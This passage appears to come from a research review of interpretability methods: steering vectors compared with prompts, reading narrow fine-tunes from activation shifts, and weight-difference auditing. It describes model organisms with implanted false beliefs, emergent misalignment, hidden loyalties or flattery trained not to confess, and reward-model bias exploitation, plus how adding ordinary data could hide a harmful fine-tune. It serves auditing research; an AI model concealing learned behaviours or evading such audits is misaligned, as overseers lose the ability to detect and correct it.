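| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Fixed vector, one layer, from averages | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector, one layer, trained | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed vector, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
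| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

One fixed vector at one layer scored well below the prompt in all three models. Its score depended on the coherence requirement, and when this was lowered to 80 out of 100, the trained version reached 79, 89 and 72. Varying the strength by token helped considerably when intervening at one layer but made little difference when intervening at all layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant-strength intervention to the appropriate tokens.

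The advantage over prompting in the last row is small for the two Llama models, and the comparison is slightly biased towards steering. The prompt's scores include answers where it failed, while the replacements were trained only on answers where it succeeded. The same language model also scored the trait when selecting the training answers and in the final test. On AxBench, a larger benchmark with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models, varying the strength at every layer scored 0.87 and 1.12 out of 2, against 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. In the smaller model, however, the answers addressed the question noticeably less well.

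Instructions about format were harder to replace. The IFEval benchmark tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or answering in JSON. A fixed vector at one layer barely raised compliance with these instructions in three of four models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, compliance was 10.6 per cent without the vector and 10.7 per cent with it. Varying the vector's strength at one layer raised compliance to between 55 and 66 per cent across the four models, compared with between 62 and 86 per cent for the written instruction.

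Part of the gap comes from instructions that contain a specific value. Five types of instruction in the test need one, such as "in 3 sections", and a single vector for "use sections" can't specify the 3. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these types out, varying the strength at every layer did better than prompting in three of the four models. A separate vector could be used for each number, but adding a new number would then be harder than stating it in a prompt.

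The varying-strength replacements that produced 55 to 66 per cent compliance were trained to make the correct answers more likely, without regard to the intermediate activations. When Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained the same one-layer replacements to match the prompted activations, compliance fell to between 22 and 48 per cent. For several types of instruction, the match hardly improved during training, which suggests that the prompt shifts activations along more than one direction. Since a simpler change often produced the same behaviour, a vector that successfully imitates a prompt does not show that the prompt's own effect was concentrated.

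For flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method reproduced the shift in activations that the prompt causes. They divided the size of the error by the size of the real shift, so a score of 1 is no better than doing nothing. Methods that acted at one layer scored above 1 at that layer but below 1 further on, after later layers had changed their effect. The version that acted at every layer with varying strength came much closer. From layer 10 onwards, it matched the original instruction's activations more closely than paraphrases of the instruction did.

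### When one altered token can replace an added one

These experiments fit a replacement to examples and then test how well it works. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask when an exact replacement exists. For a single attention head, they compare the effect of appending a token to the prompt with the effect of altering the existing last token's activation.

A head computes a query q from the activation at the current position, and a key k and a value v from each position it reads. Position j receives the weight a = exp(q·k/√d), where d is the width of the head, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. If the existing last token has weight a₁ and value v₁, and the added token would have weight a₂ and value v₂, the altered token can stand in for both provided that

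new weight = a₁ + a₂, and new value = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂)/(a₁ + a₂).

For example, suppose the existing token has weight 3 and value 2, and the added token has weight 1 and value 10. Together they contribute 3 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 16 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight. A single token with weight 4 and value 4 contributes the same amounts. The other positions are unchanged, so the head's output is the same.

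A steering vector has to set both the value and the weight correctly with one change to an activation. Moving the activation part of the way towards the added token's activation gives the right value, but usually the wrong weight. Zhu and Zhu correct the weight by also moving the activation along a direction that affects the key but not the value. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and the head's values have 128, at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on the value. The proof needs only one of them to change the weight for the given query.

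The match holds for the query used to construct it, but later tokens will have different queries. Suppose a later query gives the existing token weight 1 and the added token weight 3. The weighted average of their values should then be (1 × 2 + 3 × 10)/4 = 8, but the altered token still has the value 4. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts act much more strongly at some tokens than at others, which suggests that such changes in weight are common in practice.

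Zhu and Zhu show that, for one added token, the match stays exact if the change in the query is perpendicular to two vectors. One is the difference between the two tokens' keys, which determines their relative weights, and the other is the change that steering makes to the key. In a head of width 128, the query can therefore vary freely in at least 126 dimensions. For any other change, the error grows at most in proportion to how far the query has moved within the remaining one or two dimensions.

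A single alteration can also match a longer prompt for one query, but each additional token can add another direction in which the query must not change if the match is to hold. A prompt of 20 tokens could impose 21 of these constraints on the same head, and a prompt of 127 tokens could leave no direction in which the query can change. Altering more of the existing tokens doesn't necessarily help, because their keys add constraints in the same way.

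In tests on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the error was very small for harmless changes in the query and grew as the query moved away from them. The error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. The tests used the model's real attention computation, including the normalisation and word-order information that the proof ignores.

The result is still local. The proof holds the activations at all other positions fixed, but in a running model an intervention changes them from the next layer onwards. The proof also covers only one head. A layer has many heads that take the same activation as input, and each may need a different alteration. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that an exact match for all of them may not exist. The vector also depends on the particular prompt, text and query, so it isn't a reusable steering vector.

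For their practical tests, Zhu and Zhu therefore switch to steering vectors computed from average activations. They justify this by comparing the two kinds of vector for a safety instruction in OLMo 3 7B. They describe the vectors as highly correlated in the main text but claim only partial alignment in the appendix, so the theory gives limited support to the experiments that follow.

Zhu and Zhu added a vector only at the last input token, or at that token and the next four. They tested this on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and ending the solution to a mathematics problem in either of two formats. The short intervention often kept much of the control that steering at every token provides, and it did less damage to the model's accuracy on general questions or mathematics. On the format tasks,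 the vector influenced the last line of a solution that could be thousands of tokens long.

The written instruction did well on positive writing, politeness and putting the answer in a box, while steering did better on refusals and on giving the answer in plain text. Models tend to box mathematical answers, and Zhu and Zhu suggest that steering may be most useful when an instruction goes against such a tendency, as the plain-text one does. They compared steering with prompts of only one or two sentences, and a more emphatic instruction might have narrowed the difference.

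A steering vector needs to be stronger when it is applied at fewer positions. Zhu and Zhu show that applying it strongly at one position can approximate applying it weakly at many, if the weak strength is multiplied by the total attention weight of all those positions divided by the weight of the chosen one. With ten equally weighted positions, the vector should be ten times as strong at the single position. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by this formula produced the smallest average error in the attention output of those they tried, though it may not be the best strength for behaviour.

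Heyman and Vandeputte found that a vector at one layer did much worse than a prompt. Zhu and Zhu's results may differ because the two tests measure different traits and allow different losses of coherence or accuracy. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the original general score, a fairly loose limit. Steering one input token might also work well because attention lets later tokens draw on the altered activation to different degrees, much as they would draw on an instruction. A vector added at every token lacks this variation until later layers introduce it.

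### Which effects a single vector reproduces

A single vector seems to work best when an instruction changes the manner of the answer in the same way for every input. Examples include refusal, politeness, some personality traits and, at least in LLaVA-OneVision, answering with a number instead of "yes". In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, however, matching a prompt's full effect on personality traits required a vector at every layer. A single vector seems to work less well when the model must select different information from each input, as in the counting examples that began with an irrelevant question, or when the instruction contains a detail such as the number of sections.

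All three papers test whether a vector can produce a prompt's effect, but none tests whether subtracting the vector removes that effect while the prompt is still there. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted and tested their maps only from prompt A to prompt B, and the other two papers evaluate only whether steering produces a behaviour. So they offer evidence that a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that it is necessary.

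Some of the arithmetic also applies to removing an instruction. If h_A and h_B are the activations under the two prompts and μ is the mean shift, adding μ to h_A leaves an error of h_B − h_A − μ. Subtracting μ from h_B leaves the same error with its sign reversed, so translation explains the shift equally well in both directions. The regrouping is harder to reverse. In the invented example, the emotion question shrank the difference between topics to a third of its size. Undoing that means multiplying by three, which also triples any error along that direction. If the question had removed the difference entirely, no map applied to that activation could recover it.

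Subtracting an instruction's effect at one layer may not remove its effect on behaviour, because the instruction is still in the input and attention heads in later layers can attend to it and add the effect again. Heyman and Vandeputte's local measurements suggest which layer to try. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work had found best for steering was either the last one with a large local effect or the one just after it. Subtracting the vector there would leave less for later layers to restore. This would be worth testing, especially for instructions hidden in a web page or document, which nobody knows to delete.

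A fine-tuned model has no instruction to delete. Fine-tuning and a prompt might also produce the same bad behaviour through shifts in different directions, so a vector that reproduces the prompt's effect could be useless for correcting the fine-tuned model. Finding out requires comparing the two shifts directly and then trying to remove the one caused by fine-tuning.

Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that the timing of a correction may also matter. In one of their examples, steering a single token led the model to begin its answer with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. The vector might have set a lasting internal state, or the word "Sorry" might have been enough to make a refusal the natural continuation. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, subtracting the vector after the first word would be too late, because the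 model would still be continuing an answer that begins with "Sorry".

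## Narrow fine-tuning detected on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on one subject also changes its activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, to their original versions. They found that the subject of the training could often be worked out from this change.

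All 33 are model organisms, which are models trained to have a known, unusual property so that researchers can test methods on them. Minder and colleagues taught twenty of them false facts by fine-tuning four models on sets of 40,000 synthetic documents that treat a falsehood as true. One set recommends baking cakes at 450°F with butter straight from the freezer. Another reports that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, but they rejected it.

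The other 13 models came from earlier work. Six were trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice, and show emergent misalignment, harmful behaviour that extends well beyond the subject of the training. Six play a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf", without revealing it. The last was trained only on number sequences, which still gave it a preference for cats.

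### Turning a mean shift into words

Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts and recorded the activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the shift in activations from the original model to the fine-tuned one across all the texts, which largely cancels out anything specific to a particular text. They then used three methods to find out what each model's five mean shifts represent.

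The logit lens treats the mean shift as the model's final activation and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes a variant that drops this assumption. It first multiplies the mean shift by a matrix that estimates how a small change at the layer where the shift was measured would alter the final activation, then converts the result into token scores.

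Patchscope uses the fine-tuned model as the decoder. The prompt is a pattern such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", which encourages the model to repeat whatever comes last. The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the mean shift and records which tokens the model predicts next. The prompt's wording affects the result, so Minder and colleagues used three different prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all three. They tried 30 scales and used a language model to pick the one that gave the largest set of related words.

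In the third method, steering, Minder and colleagues added the mean shift to the activation at every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests. They used the greatest strength that kept the answers coherent. When the request was for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice began its answer with "Triple the risk to make returns?", and the one trained on number sequences wrote about coffee for cats.

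Patchscope gave clearer results than the logit lens. GPT-5 mini judged the top 20 tokens for each mean shift, and at the best of the five positions it counted between 20 and 80 per cent of them as relevant to the training, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tune. Average activations from either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. GPT-5 mini was more lenient than the two other graders Minder and colleagues tried, but all three found many more relevant tokens for the mean shift than for the average activations. Steered answers also resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than unsteered ones did.

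The choice of layer mattered, as we would expect from Billa's results on depth. In two small models trained on false facts, the decoded tokens were most relevant at the last layer, but steering worked best at the middle layer. The trace also appeared after the first five tokens, up to the 128th, though it was generally weaker and less consistent there.

Other methods can read the same kind of shift. *Activation Oracles* (2025) passed the vectors to a model trained to explain activations, and an agent using its explanations did about as well on the models with emergent misalignment, even though the explaining model had not been trained on differences between models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that produced the secret word for most of the guessing-game models it tested but did worse than Minder and colleagues' method on emergent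 misalignment. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that crosscoders built for narrow fine-tunes reach comparable scores on false facts and emergent misalignment. The signal is therefore unlikely to come from the way Minder and colleagues tuned Patchscope.

### What an agent could work out from the shift

Judging which tokens are relevant is easier for someone who already knows what the model was fine-tuned for. For a fairer test, Minder and colleagues gave the decoded tokens and steered answers to a language-model agent, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning without any hints about the subject. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Comparison agents were given ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could send up to 50 prompts, but had no information about activations.

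A grader given the true purpose scored each agent's description from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentages of models for which the agent scored at least 2 and at least 4. The GPT-5 results use five runs per model, and those for GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, use one.

| Agent | Information | Prompts allowed | Score 2 or more | Score 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Mean shifts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
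| GPT-5 | Mean shifts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Mean shifts | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Mean shifts | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Chat only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

The advantage is large and holds with both agents. An agent that had the mean shifts but sent no prompts did much better than one that could send 50. The size of the advantage at the higher score is less certain. Minder and colleagues say the shifts make the agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but they calculate that ratio from a baseline of 1 per cent. With GPT-5 Chat, the ratio is 10.

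An agent can also score 2 by naming only the general subject of the training. "Business strategy" would be enough for documents about why one company's productivity rose. An agent examining a model trained on bad medical advice would only need to mention medicine, not notice that the advice was bad. GPT-5 with no prompts reliably noticed harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models with emergent misalignment. The trace therefore seems to reveal the subject of the training more readily than what is wrong with it, so an auditor would still have to question the model about that subject.

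The agents that could only chat did very well on the guessing-game models, whose answers make it obvious that they are playing a game. The mean shifts help most when the model's answers to ordinary questions reveal little about its fine-tuning.

### Removing the mean shift

To find out whether the mean shift does anything, Minder and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text and undid the part of the shift that lies along it. If h is the original activation, h′ the fine-tuned one and μ the mean shift, they replaced h′ at every token with

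h̃ = Ph + (I − P)h′, where P = μμᵀ/‖μ‖².

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along μ, and I − P keeps the rest. The new activation therefore matches the original model's activation along μ and the fine-tuned model's activation in all perpendicular directions. This is the necessity test described earlier, with the mean shift as the chosen direction.

They measured the result by the change in the model's loss,

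Δ = loss with the replacement − loss without it.

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. A positive Δ means the replacement made the model's predictions worse.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the mean shift is a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time, and the dataset has no unrelated text on which this would raise the loss. If this is right, removing the mean shift should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data and lower it on unrelated text.

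They tested this on three small models and averaged the results over three false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. On unrelated text, the loss fell in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as predicted, but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B.

Any replacement might disturb a model, so Minder and colleagues needed a baseline. They ran the original model on chat data and used the difference between its activations at two random token positions as the direction. The model produces both activations itself, so their difference probably lies along directions that later layers use. A randomly chosen vector would be a weak baseline, because those layers may hardly respond to movement along it. Across 64 such pairs, the average effect was close to zero in Qwen and Llama.

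The baseline was higher in Gemma. Minder and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning having moved Gemma's activations much further from their original values, so that restoring those values along any direction disrupts the model. The small rise on unrelated text was about the same size as the baseline, so it could be due to this general disruption rather than the mean shift itself. The rise on the fine-tuning data was still far above the baseline.

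The baseline doesn't control for how far the replacement moves the activations. If δ is the shift h′ − h, replacing the activation along a unit vector u moves it by |δ·u|, and the average of δ·u is greatest when u points along the mean shift μ. The replacement therefore probably moved the activations further along μ than along the baseline directions, and some of the larger effect may come from distance alone. A control that moved the activations equally far along another direction would separate the effect of distance from that of direction. The fall in loss on unrelated text is harder to explain by distance, since a larger disturbance would normally make predictions worse.

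The test also doesn't show how much of the fine-tuning lies along μ. Suppose fine-tuning lowered the loss on the cake documents from 2.0 to 1.2, and the replacement raised it to 1.3. The replacement would have undone only an eighth of the improvement. Minder and colleagues report how much the replacement changes the loss, but they don't compare this with the drop from fine-tuning. They also don't check whether the model still recommends 450°F after the replacement.

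The fall in loss on unrelated text is the most encouraging result for correction. It suggests that removing the mean shift would slightly improve general prediction in two of the three models. It is still unclear whether this would also remove the false belief.

### Mixing in unrelated data

If the mean shift comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects to the training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts (ratios of 1:0.1 to 1:2). They measured how well the model had learned the false fact by averaging its scores on three tests: a choice between the true and false versions, open questions about the subject, and a comparison in which the model reads a description of each version and reasons about which is more likely.

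Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 web texts were enough to reduce it to the baseline, but the model also learned the false fact less well. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B needed more web text and lost less of the fact. At a ratio of 1:1, no agent averaged above 2, and at 1:2, steering with the mean shift hardly affected the subject of any model's answers. Some relevant tokens still appeared in Qwen at every ratio.

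Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened the trace in Qwen3 1.7B, but the model again learned the false fact somewhat less well. LoRA's low-rank updates do not cause the trace. Most of the 33 models had such updates, but the trace became slightly stronger when Minder and colleagues repeated some of the training with full fine-tuning. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, they could decode relevant tokens from the average activation without subtracting the original model's activation.

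Minder and colleagues also tried concept ablation, which removes chosen directions from the activations during training so that the model can't use them to lower its loss. They removed the directions of all five mean shifts at the middle layer. This weakened the trace only modestly, and the agent's scores moved in the intended direction in just one of three models. They don't establish why, but the model may learn to represent the subject along other directions, or at layers where no directions were removed.

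The effect of mixing seriously limits this method's use for catching harmful fine-tunes. Someone who wanted to hide a fine-tune could add ordinary text to the data, and they would lose little by doing so if their model behaved like Qwen or Gemma. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' output scores instead of their activations, criticises the method for needing a very salient signal.

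### Why broad fine-tuning leaves a fainter trace

Developers train commercial assistants on many subjects and tasks at once, so this training resembles the mixed datasets more than the cake documents. Minder and colleagues looked for traces of such training by comparing the original and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found no clear difference from the baseline except in Qwen, where a mean shift decoded into seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", which may or may not have been common in the training data.

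This null result may mean that broad training produces little mean shift, or that the shift doesn't correspond to any recognisable words. A grader can easily tell that "culinary" is relevant to cakes, but it is much harder to say which words are relevant to becoming a helpful assistant. Minder and colleagues also didn't have the chat models' training data, so they gave the grader a generic description of chat training and used a public chat dataset for comparison. Their method didn't detect chat training, but chat training may still leave a common shift.

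They found an intermediate case in three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that takes images as well as text. Other researchers had adapted these versions to biomedical, food or satellite images, using training data less uniform than the synthetic documents. The trace was almost absent from the decoded tokens and faint in the steered answers. An agent that saw only the mean shifts still did better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. It lost this advantage when it could send five prompts of its own, often because it wasted them describing images in words and asking the models to describe them back.

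Minder and colleagues also compared narrow and broad training within the same model. They subtracted the activations of the base model, the version before any chat training, from those of the fine-tuned chat model, instead of subtracting the original chat model's activations. The resulting shift includes the effects of both chat training and the false-fact documents. The trace of the documents was weaker but still readable, and the agent did about as well as before in both models tested. Training on one subject can thus be easier to detect than the broader training that turns a base model into an assistant.

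This matters because much of the research on what fine-tuning does inside a model uses narrow fine-tunes, which take little compute to train and for which the researcher knows the right answer. In their informal note *narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum warn that the training loss covers only a small part of such a model's behaviour, so the rest can change in odd ways. The mean shift on unrelated text looks like an example. A method for comparing models may succeed on the cake model because that model represents cakes everywhere, and it could fail on a commercial model whose training had no single subject. The finding that fine-tuning moves activations mostly along one direction may also apply only to narrow training.

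Minder and colleagues recommend that people who make model organisms mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the property they want to study. That seems sensible, but results from narrow fine-tunes can still be useful. Companies do fine-tune models on a single product or task, and someone with harmful intentions may fine-tune a model on a single set of harmful examples. A narrow fine-tune is a realistic test for those cases, as long as nobody has mixed in unrelated data.

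Mixing can also show whether a finding depends on the trace. Minder and colleagues retrained models on the three kinds of harmful advice with ordinary chat data added. This weakened the trace, but the agent still scored higher than the best chat-only agent. The harmful behaviour remained. They measured it by how often a coherent answer scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. This rate depended much more on the subject of the advice than on the added data, and was highest for financial advice and lowest for medical advice. So emergent misalignment is not simply a by-product of training only on harmful examples.

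### A readable direction is not the whole change

The methods for reading the mean shift discard the information needed to measure how concentrated the activation changes are. The experiments therefore don't establish that a narrow fine-tune moves activations along one direction, or that removing this direction would undo the fine-tune.

Patchscope and steering first rescale the mean shift to the length of a typical activation, and the logit lens normalises it too. A mean shift of length 1 would therefore give much the same words as one of length 20 in the same direction. Averaging over 10,000 texts also hides most of the variation between them, as in the earlier example of flattery, so the decoded words could be clear even if 99 per cent of the typical shift lay in other directions.

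The comparison with the base model shows that this can happen in practice. The shift measured there also includes the effects of chat training, which changes a model's behaviour far more than the cake documents do, yet the agent could still detect the cake content. The readable part of a shift may be the part that corresponds most closely to a few words.

A mean shift on unrelated text also can't include changes that appear only on related text. A model that represents "cake" while processing a news report doesn't need to represent 450°F until someone asks how to bake a cake, and the change that supplies the temperature might appear only then. This would fit the agents' results, since they usually found the subject but found the specific facts much less often.

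The mixed models provide the most direct evidence that the trace and the learned content can weaken by different amounts. In Qwen and Gemma, adding web text removed most of the trace but much less of the false belief. Minder and colleagues repeated the replacement test on the models trained at a ratio of 1:2. Undoing the shift along the mean direction still raised the loss on the synthetic documents by roughly half as much as in the unmixed models. The direction therefore still affected these models' predictions, even though steering with the mean shift no longer revealed the subject.

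Measuring concentration would require knowing what share of the total shift size the mean shift accounts for, both on unrelated texts and on texts about the subject of the training. Minder and colleagues don't report these shares. They would be best calculated separately for each token position, because activations at the first few tokens are often abnormally large and would dominate a combined total. One would then remove the mean shift and ask the model how hot the oven should be. If it still answered 450°F, removing the shift would have made the fine-tune harder to detect without correcting it.

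## Low-rank structure in fine-tuned weights and features

Anyone who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can find the change by subtraction. Unlike a shift in activations, this change doesn't depend on which texts a researcher runs through the model. If it has a simple structure, a researcher might be able to work out what fine-tuning did, and perhaps undo part of it, without first guessing which texts bring out the behaviour.

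### Splitting a weight change into parts

Let ΔW be a fine-tuned weight matrix minus the original. Singular value decomposition, which also finds the main directions in a matrix of shifts, rewrites ΔW as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and writes the result along the direction u. The terms run from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the rank is the number of terms with a nonzero singular value.

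Suppose fine-tuning changes a 2 × 2 matrix by ΔW = [3 0; 4 5], where the semicolon separates the rows. The decomposition is

[3 0; 4 5] = [1.5 1.5; 4.5 4.5] + [1.5 −1.5; −0.5 0.5].

The singular values are √45 (about 6.7) and √5 (about 2.2). Their squares add up to 50, as do the squares of the four entries, so the first term accounts for 45/50, or 90 per cent, of the change. The stable rank is this total divided by the largest squared singular value, which gives 50/45, or about 1.1, although the ordinary rank is 2.

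The first term turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 9) and the input (1, −1) into zero. The second term turns (1, −1) into (3, −1). If the model's inputs to this matrix all lay along (1, −1), the first term would contribute nothing to the activation shift, despite making up 90 per cent of the weight change, and the second term would produce the whole shift. The decomposition gives every input direction equal importance, but the shift depends on the inputs that texts actually produce.

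In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only 200 numbers and used a random projection to turn them into changes to the weights of RoBERTa, an early language model. This reached 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The result shows that training a few numbers can be enough to get most of the benefit of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights. The change to each weight matrix also need not be low-rank, because a random projection generally spreads each number over many weights.

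### From the weights to later activations

Prasanth (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, describes the shift that a LoRA update causes as BAx, where x is the input to the matrix. This is exact if both models supply the same x. Once an earlier layer has changed, the fine-tuned model supplies a different input x′, and the matrix's output shifts by

(W + BA)x′ − Wx = BAx′ + W(x′ − x).

The rank of the update limits only the first part. The second part carries forward changes from earlier layers and can lie in any direction that W can produce.

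Nonlinear steps spread the shift into more directions, even if fine-tuning changed only one matrix. Suppose a rank-1 update adds the same unit vector u to the residual stream on three texts. The next feed-forward block has three neurons, each of which passes on only positive input. Adding u raises every neuron's input by 1, but this is enough to switch on only one neuron per text, a different one each time. The block then adds that neuron's output, which is w₁ on the first text, w₂ on the second and w₃ on the third.

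The shifts are now u + w₁, u + w₂ and u + w₃, which span three directions. If all four vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the top direction's share falls from 100 to 67 per cent. With a thousand texts and a thousand such neurons, the shifts would span a thousand directions, and the top direction's share would be about half.

A high-rank weight change ΔW can also produce a concentrated shift. If a matrix receives nearly the same input m on every text, its output changes by nearly ΔWm each time, whatever the rank of ΔW.

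Researchers have found the top singular directions useful for monitoring. *Watch the Weights* (2025) cites earlier work in which safety fine-tuning changed activations most along these directions. Its method records the range of alignment between activations and each direction on ordinary text, then flags inputs that fall outside that range. But according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, nobody had compared methods of this kind with methods based on mean activation differences, so it is unclear which finds more.

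### Keeping one direction from every matrix

An unwanted behaviour would be simple to separate out if the largest term of each weight change held it and the smaller terms held everything else. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) claims something close to this for behaviours that models have learned to hide.

The test models come from AuditBench, a collection of 56 models by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). It covers 14 behaviours, including flattering deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a particular country. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a longer online account of the method, explains that half the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and half from chat transcripts demonstrating it. All were then adversarially trained not to confess to it when asked. Anthropic reports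 that the models trained on documents confessed on more than half of held-out prompts before adversarial training, and on fewer than 2 per cent after the more effective version of that training.

All 56 models use LoRA. In the online account's example, most of the weight changes had stable ranks between 1 and 2. This suggested that the largest term might hold the behaviour and the next one the training not to confess. The method therefore keeps only the largest term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, of each weight change. The resulting model answers 15 general questions about its own habits, and GPT-5 proposes ten possible behaviours from these answers. The attempt succeeds if another language model judges one of them correct.

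In one example, a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. It answered that it sometimes hedges too much when it had its full weight change, but with the rank-1 version of that change it said it was too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

The method succeeded in 85 to 98 per cent of attempts with models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 per cent with models trained on transcripts. It worked better on overt behaviours, such as deferring to users, than on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in how much the models can report about themselves. Even before adversarial training, the transcript models confessed only 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the document models. The transcript models also had higher stable ranks,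 so their two stages of training may be harder to separate.

The impressive results for the document models don't establish that the behaviour sits in the first term. The ICML paper's other method, adversarial decoding, leaves the weights unchanged and amplifies the difference between the two models' output scores. It performed about as well, so recovering these behaviours doesn't require separating them by rank. Truncation also makes the weight change smaller, by up to half of its squared size when the stable rank is 2. Shrinking the whole change by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from size alone. Keeping only the second term would test the explanation more directly, since the resulting model should lack the behaviour but still refuse to confess to it.

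The online account calls the explanation speculative, and its last experiment suggests that one term won't be enough in general. That experiment applied the method to a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases in the system that scores its answers. With rank 1, GPT-5 identified none of the biases. With rank 2 or rank 3, it identified three, using up to ten guesses.

A second stage of training can suppress a behaviour without removing it, which is the more worrying implication for correction. Here it suppressed the model's reports of its own habit, but a developer who trains a model to stop giving bad advice could face the same problem. One untested repair is to reverse the method by subtracting the first term and keeping the rest. A test of this repair should also measure what the model does, since these experiments mostly measured its descriptions of itself.

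### Whether the shift follows single features

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for simple structure. If fine-tuning on arithmetic moved activations mainly along one feature, such as "step in a calculation", the change would be compact and easy to interpret.

Chopra looked for such matches in the fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B described earlier, comparing the main directions of each shift with the features of an autoencoder trained on the original model. In the arithmetic fine-tune at layer 7, the main direction had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with at least ten features. A language model classified five of these ten as unrelated trivia, two as formatting, two as foreign languages, one as code and none as reasoning. The main direction also matched several features in the other tasks, so the shifts did not correspond to single features.

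The ten features that match the main direction must overlap a good deal with one another, so the matches don't show that the direction combines ten separate concepts. If the features were perpendicular, at most three could have a cosine above 0.5 with the direction, because the squared cosines between a unit vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. The main direction may be something the features share, such as a coordinate in which activations are always large. Chopra's centring also hides any feature that fine-tuning raised equally on every text.

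In a second test, Chopra moved the original activations slightly along these directions and recorded which features switched on or off. At layer 22, code features made up five of the 20 features listed for arithmetic and four of the ten for a task on logical relations between sentences, although neither task involves programming.

Chopra's analysis keeps the ten most disturbed features for each direction that passes a threshold. Three directions passed at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the analysis counted 30 disturbed features at layer 7 and ten at layer 22. Chopra also concludes from these counts that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, but the counts depend on how many directions passed and are little evidence of how many features changed.

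Fine-tuning might also change when existing features are active without adding new ones. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the base versions of six models with two to nine billion parameters, then used them to reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. Reconstruction error grew by only 7 to 8 per cent in total. Most of the increase came from the change of text, and the rest came from the change of model.

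Similarity between the two models' activations could explain this, so Galichin and colleagues also looked at tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly one token in seven. For these tokens, they divided the error in reconstructing the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the autoencoders captured part of what had changed. Only 10 to 50 per cent of the features active in either model were active in both. But the autoencoders have 65,536 features and could approximate a new direction by combining many old ones, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that fine-tuning created no new directions.

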